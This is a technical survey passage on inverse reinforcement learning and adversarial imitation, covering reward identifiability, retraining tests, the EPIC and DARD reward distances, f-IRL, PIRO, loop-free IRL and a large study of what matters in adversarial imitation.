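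The transfer experiments on altered mazes and ants are more valuable than the theory. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC did best across the five tests, and came close to an agent trained with SAC on the true reward. Rewards saved at six points late in training all transferred well, so the success didn't depend on stopping at one particular point. The results are learning curves over five random seeds. They extend AIRL's original empirical claim to harder cases, but weaken the suggestion that any policy optimiser works. Neither paper strengthens the recovery theorem.

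### Fixing a normalisation in advance

Economists usually deal with ambiguity by making an assumption about the reward before estimating it. For instance, a model of when a firm replaces an engine may set the reward of one action to zero in every state. This assumption is called a *normalisation*, and the action is called an *anchor*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this. The user chooses a reference policy μ and a function g, and requires the average reward over μ's actions in each state s to equal g(s). The expert's policy leaves exactly one number per state undetermined, and this requirement fixes it. The method, GenPQR, has three steps.

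1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, u(s,a).
2. Find the long-run value of following μ when the reward is u − g. This value satisfies Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')], with a' drawn from μ. Repeated regression on the recorded transitions gives an estimate.
3. Return r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (the average of Q over μ's actions in s) + g(s).

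The fork with two routes to a goal shows what this adds. Each step there had a true reward of −1, the left route took two steps and the right route five, and the advantages at the junction were −0.049 for going left and −3.049 for going right. Suppose we know that going left, and every step along a route, has a reward of −1. In step 2, each remaining step of a route then contributes 0 − (−1) = 1, so Q is −0.049 + 1 + 1 = 1.951 for going left and −3.049 + 1 + 4 = 1.951 for going right. Step 3 gives both the true reward of −1. If someone blocks the left route, an agent trained on this reward will go right.

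If we had wrongly set all the known rewards to 0, the same calculation would have given 0 for left and −3 for right. That reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in the original environment, but after the left route is blocked, an agent without an entropy bonus would push against the wall forever. The reward transfers only if the normalisation is true of the expert, not just a convention. If we only want to compare policies in the original environment, the normalisation makes no difference, and log π_E is a good enough reward.

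Unlike AIRL's theorem, the guarantees for GenPQR allow random dynamics and rewards that depend on the action. They still assume a maximum-entropy expert, the correct γ and a correct normalisation. The error in the recovered reward is at most

√C · [error in Q + (1 + γ√K/(1 − γ)) · error in u],

where C is the largest ratio between μ's and the expert's probability for an action, and K combines this with how well the recorded states cover those that μ would visit. Even in the best case, K = 1, the factor multiplying the classifier's error is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. With standard learning methods and n transitions, the statistical part of the error shrinks like 1/√n, but the classifier's share grows as 1/√p, where p is a lower bound on the probability of any action. An expert who almost never takes some actions therefore reveals little about their rewards.

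The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that requires a single anchor action and learns from the transitions that follow it. They used a synthetic problem with known rewards and 100 random seeds. Both methods used the same policy, estimated by AIRL, and ignored AIRL's reward. With 200 trajectories and a rarely chosen anchor, the mean squared error was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an often chosen anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions was raised to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. These tests measure reward recovery where the normalisation is correct by construction, and they don't retrain a policy under new dynamics.

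In a further test, the normalisation came from data. A separate set of trajectories recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions, which is enough to estimate the expert's average reward in each state. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. Medical records might supply such data if they list patients' outcomes under standard care. For a robot, somebody would have to measure the reward, which inverse reinforcement learning is often meant to avoid.

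## Freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it

Even when the demonstrations determine the reward, training may not find it, and the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward is a poor guide to whether it did. Joint training corrects a wrongly high reward only in states the policy still visits. For example, once neither the expert nor the policy enters a dead end in a maze, later updates to the reward network can raise the reward there again undetected. A new policy starts with random actions, so it visits states that the trained policy stopped visiting long ago. If the reward is wrongly high in those states, it stays that way because the reward is now frozen.

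### The retraining test

The usual check has four steps.

1. Train the reward and the policy together, then freeze the reward.
2. Initialise a new policy at random.
3. Train it by reinforcement learning on the frozen reward alone.
4. Score it by the true reward, and compare it with a policy that the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

The comparison in step 4 guards against blaming the reward for a weak algorithm. Training the new policy in the original environment tests whether the reward contains enough information to teach the task from scratch. Training it in an altered environment also tests transfer. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call the policy from joint training the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*. The pouring robot's drop from 84.7% to 34% was the difference between its sampler and its relearner. McKinney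 and colleagues argue that if only the sampler works, the method has learned a policy, and the reward at most helped during training.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward fails this test if the algorithm can't optimise it, and a bad one passes if its errors don't affect the best policy in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

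In their subtler gridworld example, two rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds, so retraining under that condition can't distinguish them. But one includes a "cliff" worth −4, and if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for that reward takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge.

### Comparing two rewards without a policy

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes two reward functions of the form R(s,a,s') and a *coverage distribution*, a collection of transitions used to compare them. The calculation has three parts.

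First, it removes reward shaping. For each transition it computes

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S and S' are states drawn independently of each other and A is a random action. If someone has added γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term falls by Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s falls by Φ(s) too, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The average for leaving s' cancels γΦ(s') in the same way, and the last term cancels what remains, including any constant shift.

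Second, it removes differences in scale, and third, it compares the results. The Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of C values does both, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

If a reward depends only on the current state, R = g(s), C simplifies to γ(g(s') − the average of g). EPIC then correlates the two rewards over the states where the transitions end. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1 and the learned rewards are 3, 1 and 2. If the transitions end in each state equally often, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5, although retraining would have shown no difference.

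EPIC ignores shaping only if the shaping uses the state the agent actually reaches. The advantage that AIRL learns from states and actions instead incorporates the next state under the training dynamics, so its EPIC distance from the true reward is positive, as it should be when assessing transfer.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, then

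(return of π_A under R_A) − (return of π_B under R_A) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖ · EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K is the largest factor by which either policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution does, so K is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is at least 1,600. If every reward has about the same magnitude m, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200m. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125, and usually far below it, because K is usually far larger than 1. The theorem supports using the distance, but only experiments can show whether distances like those of trained networks predict behaviour.

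There is no matching lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues explain why no distance between rewards could have one. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, every policy earns the same return, so training on even a terrible reward does no harm.

EPIC is fast to compute. On a simple task with a point moving along a line, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while retraining policies with three random seeds would have taken about four hours. Correlating episode returns is simpler and also fast, but it gave a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that differed only by shaping. Shaping adds a term that depends on the starting state, so it distorts episode returns whenever the start varies.

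### The maze audit

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the moved-wall maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer experiment. They learned rewards in four ways: regression, which fitted a network to the true reward's values; preference learning, which fitted one to comparisons between pairs of five-step segments, labelled using the true reward; and the state-only and state-action versions of AIRL. They then trained new policies on each frozen reward with nine random seeds, in both the original maze and the altered one.

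They also built a reward, "Mirage", to make the tests give a wrong result. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward over two sets of transitions, one from random actions and one from a policy that switches between random and expert actions. The last three columns give average true returns, where higher is better.

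| Reward | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, mixed rollouts | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference learning | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
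| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both AIRL policies from joint training did about as well as one trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same learned rewards, even in the same maze, did about as badly as policies trained on the mirage reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions the jointly trained policies take, but not on those a new policy encounters.

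The distances are consistent with this. Converted back to correlations with the true reward, they give 0.35 on random rollouts and 0.67 on mixed ones for the state-only reward, and −0.20 and −0.60 for the state-action reward. So once shaping is removed, the state-action reward tends to be lower where the true reward is higher. Entanglement with the old dynamics can't fully explain its failure, because the dynamics are unchanged in the original maze, where a perfectly learned advantage would have had the same best policy as the true reward.

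Fu and colleagues had reported a much better result for state-only AIRL. In their altered maze it scored −8.82, 0.37 below the −8.45 achieved with the true reward. In the audit, the gap in the altered maze was about 16. Fu and colleagues gave no retraining result for the original maze, where the failure found in the audit is most surprising.

The audit is only weak evidence that AIRL can't learn this reward. Gleave and colleagues say they aimed to evaluate distances, not learning algorithms. They tuned regression and preference learning but ran AIRL with the near-default settings of an open-source implementation. They picked the best of five AIRL runs, which favours AIRL but means each AIRL row describes a single learned reward. The other two methods also had much richer data, since they could query the true reward on both good and bad behaviour, while AIRL had only 100,000 steps of expert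 demonstrations.

The implementations also differed. The audit used a neural network with two layers of 32 units for g, whereas Fu and colleagues had used a linear g, and it trained policies with PPO instead of TRPO. A more flexible g has more freedom to take odd values away from the data. Later experiments with PPO inside AIRL did produce rewards that transferred to altered mazes. Still, the audit shows that nobody could have told from the jointly trained policies alone that these two rewards were useless for training a new one.

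It also gives EPIC limited support. In both mazes, the two rewards with small EPIC distances trained good policies and the two with large distances trained bad ones. This is an easy test because the four learned rewards fall into two well-separated groups, but Gleave and colleagues also saved rewards throughout training and found that distance and lost return rose and fell together.

Mirage shows how EPIC can fail. On random rollouts its distance was 0.017, smaller than for either good learned reward, because random actions rarely reach the mirage. On expert rollouts the distance was almost zero. Only rollouts from the mixed policy, which gets around the wall and then strays, revealed the problem. Anyone choosing the coverage distribution therefore has to guess which transitions a future policy might take. Retraining has a similar limitation, since it tests only what the new policy finds,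 but at least that policy is trained to maximize reward.

### Scoring transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward network on transitions that no agent could make, such as a household robot jumping across a room. This is deliberate, because a transition that is impossible now might become possible under new dynamics. But the network was not trained on such transitions, and Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that its outputs for them are arbitrary and can ruin the comparison.

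They propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces the random next states with ones from a model of the environment:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

Here S' is a state that a random action can reach from s, and S'' is one that a random action can reach from s'. The rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's, and shaping still cancels. The last term pairs an S' with an S'' that may not be reachable from it, but the two are close together.

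Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Bouncing Balls, where an agent moves to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and Reacher, where a two-joint arm moves to a target. One of their rewards equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. An agent can never encounter the noise, and a policy trained on this reward did well. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true reward was nonetheless 0.642, whereas the DARD distance was zero.

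The results for learned rewards, averaged over five runs and using random rollouts, were as follows.

| Task and learned reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preference learning | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preference learning | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

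On Reacher, EPIC ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are close even though one policy earned less than half as much as the other. When Wulfe and colleagues trained a regression network on randomly paired states, so that its training data matched the transitions EPIC uses to compare rewards, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell to 0.014. This is good evidence that unfamiliar transitions had caused the large distances.

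The test conditions favoured DARD. The Bouncing Balls network received input features chosen to be sensitive to impossible jumps, and Wulfe and colleagues lengthened Reacher's time steps so that neighbouring states would differ more in reward. DARD depends on such differences because it compares each transition only with others close by. On the original point maze, where one step changes the reward very little, the distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. With time steps five times as long, the distances were 0.016 and 0.006.

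The objection is weak for the maze audit of AIRL because neither AIRL reward there depends on the next state, so pairing states at random doesn't change the reward values. Wulfe and colleagues, who didn't test AIRL, make a similar observation about their own maze rewards, which learned not to depend on the next state because the true reward doesn't.

DARD is the better choice if the environment will stay the same, and EPIC is better if the dynamics may change and the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If the learned reward does depend on the next state, neither distance reliably predicts how it will behave under new dynamics, and retraining in several altered environments would be more informative.

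### A better sampler can leave a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make retraining fail. They studied preference learning, which has a loop similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning. A policy produces rollouts, a simulated judge compares pairs of segments, a network fits a reward to the judgements, and the policy trains on that reward before producing more rollouts.

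On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds. Total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training improved the sampler but made the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because a skilled sampler produces mostly skilled behaviour. With eight million steps, the compared segments clustered at high true returns, while with one million they covered the whole range. A reward fitted to the first set is based on many comparisons between good and very good running, but few that would help a new policy learn to start running. They didn't test this explanation, for example by adding clumsy segments back into the data. In a small gridworld, training the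 sampler for longer didn't have this effect on new policies, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps.

A second gridworld, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, showed the mechanism. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers soon stay inside, so they collect little data from the outer room, and individual reward networks sometimes scored outer squares higher than any inner square. Some new policies trained on a single network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging hardly changed the samplers' own performance. Different networks rarely give the same square a falsely high reward, so averaging lowers these false peaks without changing values that are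 well supported by data.

Adversarial methods seem at least as exposed to this problem, because their expert data contains no clumsy behaviour and the policy produces it only early in training. This could explain why Luo and colleagues' GAIL discriminators ended up scoring clumsy behaviour above skilled behaviour, and why AIRL imitated better but transferred worse when trained with SAC and several policy updates per discriminator update. But those experiments changed the algorithm as well as the amount of policy training, so they don't isolate the cause. Nobody has yet repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with AIRL while varying only how long the policy trains between reward updates.

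### f-IRL: a discriminator that only measures

One response is to stop using the discriminator as the reward. In *f-IRL*, the reward is a separate network r(s), and a policy trains on it by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The method compares how often the expert and the policy visit each state, using an f-divergence such as the KL divergence, and changes the reward to reduce that divergence. Its gradient is

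∇L = (1/αT) · cov(Σ h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ(s_t)), Σ ∇r(s_t)),

where cov is the covariance over the policy's trajectories, T is their length, α is the weight of the entropy bonus, ρ_E and ρ are the state frequencies of the expert and the policy, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the divergence. Descending this gradient raises the reward on trajectories whose states the expert visits more than the policy does.

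Suppose, in a one-step example, that the expert enters room A 80% of the time and room B otherwise, while the policy picks each half the time. For the forward KL divergence, h(u) = −u. With α = 1, the gradient then raises A's reward in proportion to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the expert's frequency minus the policy's, and lowers B's by the same amount, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Once the frequencies agree, the gradient is zero and the reward keeps its value, whereas a GAIL discriminator would output the same value for both rooms.

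When *f-IRL* receives demonstrations, it still relies partly on adversarial training, because it fits a discriminator in every round to estimate ρ_E/ρ. The discriminator measures only the current mismatch, while the reward network accumulates the corrections from all rounds. Luo and colleagues later tried to recover the same information by averaging saved discriminators. *f-IRL* can also work without demonstrations if the user specifies how often the agent should be in each state, for example with a bell curve centred on a goal.

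The retraining test used four simulated bodies and a single expert trajectory. Each score is the new policy's true return divided by the expert's.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, average of three divergences | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

These are strong results, but the comparison with AIRL means little, because a reward that can't train its own policy is unlikely to train another. The *f-IRL* team's own SAC-based version of state-only AIRL never learned to imitate the expert, reaching 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1% on the other tasks. The team therefore retrained on the AIRL reward only for HalfCheetah.

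The more informative comparison is with maximum-entropy IRL, which needs no discriminator and did about equally well when the same team ran it with the same policy optimiser. This suggests the choice of divergence matters less than having a lasting reward that accumulates corrections.

*f-IRL* also reports a transfer test on the disabled ant, in which its reward scored 141.1, maximum-entropy IRL's 145.5, AIRL's 130.3 and the true reward 315.5. The figures for AIRL and the true reward exactly match those Fu and colleagues published, so they almost certainly come from that paper rather than new runs. The GAIL figure, −29.9, equals Fu and colleagues' GAIL score on the maze; their GAIL score on the ant was −58.8. f-IRL's 11-point lead over AIRL is too small to show that it transfers better, because the two laboratories' set-ups may have differed. All three learned rewards scored less than half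 as much as the true reward.

### Limiting the size of each reward update

*Proximal inverse reward optimisation* (PIRO) addresses instability. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the best entropy-regularised policy for the current reward. This log-likelihood equals the expert's return minus the policy's return, where the policy's return includes the entropy bonus. Its gradient is again the expert's average reward gradient minus the policy's. Small steps along this gradient are safe, but larger ones also change the policy, so the estimate made with the old policy becomes misleading.

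In the two-lever example, the expert pulls the left lever 80% of the time. The current reward is the same for both levers, so the policy pulls each half the time and the average log-likelihood is −0.69. If an update raises the left lever's reward by 6, an estimate based on the old policy predicts that the log-likelihood will rise by 1.8, to an impossible +1.11. The new policy would actually almost never pull the right lever, and the log-likelihood would fall to −1.20. The log-likelihood is highest, at −0.50, when the left lever's reward is only 1.39 higher than the right's.

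Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true log-likelihood that equals the old-policy estimate minus a penalty for changing the reward. Maximising this bound at each step guarantees that the log-likelihood never falls, similar to TRPO's guarantee for policies. The log-likelihood guarantee assumes the exact best policy for each reward, which is impossible to compute on large problems, so PIRO adjusts its step size to approximate the guarantee and adds a few reward updates to ordinary SAC.

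PIRO's developers tested it on MuJoCo locomotion, simulated robotics tasks and recorded animal behaviour, and report that it matched or beat the best existing methods in both imitation and reward recovery, with more stable training. The guarantee concerns imitation more than reward recovery. The log-likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy it produces, so all rewards that produce the same policy have the same likelihood. PIRO's reward takes the action as an input, and the objective doesn't prevent it from absorbing the value of next states under the training dynamics, as AIRL's state-action reward does.

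### Recovering a reward with no policy in the loop

The most direct way to avoid depending on a changing policy is not to train one. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced loop-free inverse reinforcement learning (LFIRL), which works from a fixed set of recordings. It begins with a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action through many small corrections. Some earlier adversarial imitation methods used diffusion models as discriminators, whereas LFIRL uses the diffusion policy as a source of information about the expert's values.

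To make those corrections, the network learns the *score*, the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. Under the maximum-entropy model the log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), taking the entropy weight as 1 and the reference policy as uniform. Since V doesn't depend on the action, the score is also the slope of Q:

∇_a log π_E(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a).

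If a driver's steering angle at a bend is normally distributed with a mean of 10° and a standard deviation of 2°, the score at 12° is −0.5, so the value of steering falls at a rate of 0.5 per degree at that angle.

1. Fit a network Q whose slope matches the score, with an extra term that keeps expert actions above slightly altered ones. Then fit V to Q by a separate regression.
2. Estimate an offset for each state and add it to both Q and V.
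3. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

The second stage is needed because slopes do not determine height. Adding any function of the state to both Q and V leaves every slope and every action probability unchanged, so the expert's policy leaves only the offset, one number per state, undetermined. A wrong offset could mislead the agent under new dynamics.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a maze, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They report that in most settings it trained two to three times faster than the fastest competing method and recovered rewards at least as well as the best ones. As with PIRO, the method's developers made the comparison themselves, and the two papers share a lead author.

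Learning a reward offline, without training a policy alongside it, removes the mismatch between the reward and the policy trained with it. But it also removes the rollouts that would have exposed places where the reward is wrongly high. The reward is reliable only near the demonstrated actions, and a new policy can move far from them. Testing a reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it is therefore at least as important for offline rewards as for adversarial ones.

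## A study of 500,000 agents: what makes adversarial imitation work

Published comparisons of adversarial methods are hard to interpret because researchers usually change several things at once, such as the reward formula, the policy optimiser and the network sizes. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) made more than 50 of these choices adjustable in a single program and used it to train over 500,000 agents. They scored the policy trained alongside the discriminator, so the study concerns imitation and not the quality of the learned rewards. However, some of the successes it covers depended little on the expert.

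### Random settings and the 95th percentile

The study used ten continuous-control tasks. Five used standard simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that aligns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Orsini and colleagues ran the door and hammer tasks in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from people. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every twentieth state-action pair.

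Orsini and colleagues chose each agent's settings independently at random. After a first sweep of more than 120,000 agents, they dropped the clearly bad values and trained over 250,000 more. An agent's score was its average true return at ten points during training, so fast learners scored higher. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the demonstrator. To judge a choice, such as one reward formula, they reported the 95th percentile of scores among all the agents that used it. This is roughly the score someone would get by trying 13 random configurations with that choice and keeping the best, because the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about one half.

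The design is good at finding choices that work with many combinations of other settings, and at identifying pairs of settings that need to be tuned together. It is less fair to a method that works only with one particular combination. It also assumes that users can pick the best of 13 configurations by true return, which is impossible without the true reward.

That assumption matters a lot on hard tasks. In the first sweep, nine in ten configurations learned almost nothing on Humanoid, where the final score was 0.06 at the 90th percentile and 0.79 at the 99th. On HalfCheetah, the 90th percentile was 0.80.

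### Rewards that pay an agent to stay alive

In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over or the hand drops the pen. Longer episodes therefore correlate with better behaviour, and an agent can learn from a reward to last longer without learning anything about the expert.

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is positive for every D between 0 and 1, while the alternative, log D, is negative. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs ½ everywhere, the agent receives 0.69 per step under −log(1 − D) and −0.69 under log D.

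| Reward formula | Total if the agent falls after 50 steps | Total if it stays up for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 35 | 693 |
| log D | −35 | −693 |

The agent learns to balance when the reward is −log(1 − D), but learns to fall over immediately when it is log D. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the policy is clumsy and the discriminator easily recognises it. If D is 0.1, each step gives a reward of −2.2, and the agent again gains by ending the episode.

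*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* used this useless discriminator, fixed at ½, to train an agent on Hopper with the reward −log(1 − D) and no demonstrations. The agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. GAIL originally achieved much higher, near-perfect scores on Hopper, so the survival bonus can't explain those by itself. But this agent is the baseline that matters for such tasks, because an imitation agent that beats random actions or cloning may have learned only to avoid falling.

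The same positive reward does harm when the expert finishes quickly, because the learner can earn more by taking longer. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so the best D for it is ½ and its reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes from 2 back to 1, so that step earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

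### Scoring the end of an episode

These biases arise because the usual code gives zero reward after an episode ends, whatever the ending meant. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* replaces the zero with a learned value. Every finished episode, the expert's as well as the learner's, moves into an artificial *absorbing state* and stays there forever. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator scores it like any other. The return from the final step T becomes

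r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(absorbing state), summed over all later time steps t.

If the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and γ = 0.99, every policy now earns a total discounted reward of 69.3 regardless of episode length, so the bias is gone. Once the discriminator has learned, the value of ending an episode depends on the demonstrations. The absorbing state earns little reward if the expert never falls, because it then appears only in the learner's data. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the absorbing state is typical of the expert's data, and reaching it sooner earns more reward.

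In one test of the correction, a simulated industrial arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People gave 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset. The agent failed completely with the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, but learned quickly with the full method, which includes the absorbing state.

Orsini and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their five tasks where survival counts, as expected from the signs of the rewards. −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards without the absorbing state, but adding that state removed the advantage. AIRL's reward then did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, log D was only marginally worse, and −log(1 − D) lagged on Humanoid and the pen. A real advantage in imitation should not disappear when the algorithm accounts for how episodes end, so this is good evidence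 that the survival bonus had produced much of the apparent advantage.

The correction has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a finite-horizon task into an infinite-horizon one, and that users must wrap the environment in extra code to add the new state.

### Holding the discriminator back

A discriminator that separates expert from learner perfectly gives the policy little guidance, so researchers often add a *regulariser* to limit how closely the discriminator can fit its data. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer of the network so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output, did best overall. The gradient penalty, a popular method from GAN research that discourages steep changes in the output, did no better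 than two standard supervised learning tools: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero.

On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, agents did very well with no regulariser. Lionel Blondé and colleagues had earlier concluded, from a single configuration, that adversarial imitation from stored data needs a gradient penalty. The larger study suggests that an unsuitable learning rate can lead to such a conclusion. Without a regulariser, the discriminator learns best at a rate of about 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times smaller than the best rate for the policy. Someone who removes the regulariser but keeps an ordinary learning rate will get poor results and blame the missing regulariser.

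The best values of the other settings also weakened the discriminator. One hidden layer was enough. The best dropout rates switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was far stronger than usual in supervised learning.

Normalising the observations, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped greatly on some tasks and hurt on others. Whether it was better to compute the means from the demonstrations or from the policy's own experience also depended on the task, and on Ant it depended on the regulariser too. Papers that compare reward formulas may not mention this setting.

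Ho and Ermon had suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save time, but the gain was very small in most environments. The cloned policy usually deteriorated within the first updates, because the discriminator and the value network that guided those updates were still random.

### Stored data and the log π term

As policy optimisers, SAC and two other *off-policy* algorithms, which reuse past experience, all needed far fewer environment steps than PPO. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, switching to an off-policy algorithm similarly cut the interaction that GAIL needs by a factor of about ten.

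That method also trains the discriminator on stored steps. In theory each stored step needs an importance weight, because the objective compares the expert with the current policy, not with a mixture of all earlier ones. The weights are hard to estimate and could make the updates very noisy, but the method worked well without them. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that the discriminator did best with as large a store as possible.

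The study left FAIRL's reward out of its main sweep because it performed so badly under off-policy training. In the comparison by Ghasemipour and colleagues, it had done about as well as AIRL's. The reward's exponential factor probably caused the poor performance. If the discriminator's log-odds reach 5, FAIRL's reward is −742, while AIRL's is 5. Limiting the size of the reward helped FAIRL significantly but hardly helped the other formulas.

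Orsini and colleagues found that subtracting log π(a|s) from the discriminator's log-odds, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance. They attribute this mainly to the use of SAC, an off-policy algorithm.

A plausible mechanism is that the formula assumes the current policy chose the learner's actions, whereas stored actions came from older policies. Suppose an old policy chose an action with probability 0.5, and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.0001. Then −log π rises from 0.7 to 9.2. This pushes the discriminator strongly towards classifying the learner's action as the expert's, and the learned function f has to fall by 8.5 to compensate. When the policy changes again, f has to readjust. Guided cost learning avoided this by using the average density of all its past controllers.

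So the result doesn't contradict the theory, which calls for the density of whatever policy generated the samples. It also isn't a reason to drop the term when the goal is to recover a reward, because an ordinary discriminator doesn't retain one. Orsini and colleagues note that AIRL's modifications were meant to produce transferable rewards, which the study's scores don't measure. The choice of optimiser also depends on the goal. SAC is better for fast imitation, but in the transfer tests on altered mazes and ants, AIRL learned better rewards with PPO.

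### Human demonstrations change the rankings

Most experiments that established these methods used demonstrations from trained agents. Unlike those agents, people pause to think, so in the same state a person may usually do nothing but occasionally act decisively. In the door and hammer recordings, the demonstrators also decided when they had finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible.

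Several rankings changed on these two tasks.

| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions, on most tasks | States without actions |
| Regularisation | Less important | More important |
| Discriminator | Size matters little | Smaller and slower to learn |

Orsini and colleagues suggest that the best reward formula changes because a finite penalty tolerates errors better when the policy cannot match the person perfectly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind −log(1 − D) has an upper limit, so the penalty for going where the person never went is finite. The reverse KL divergence behind AIRL's reward has no limit. The researchers also suspect that actions are unhelpful because the agent must often make the same movement at a different speed.

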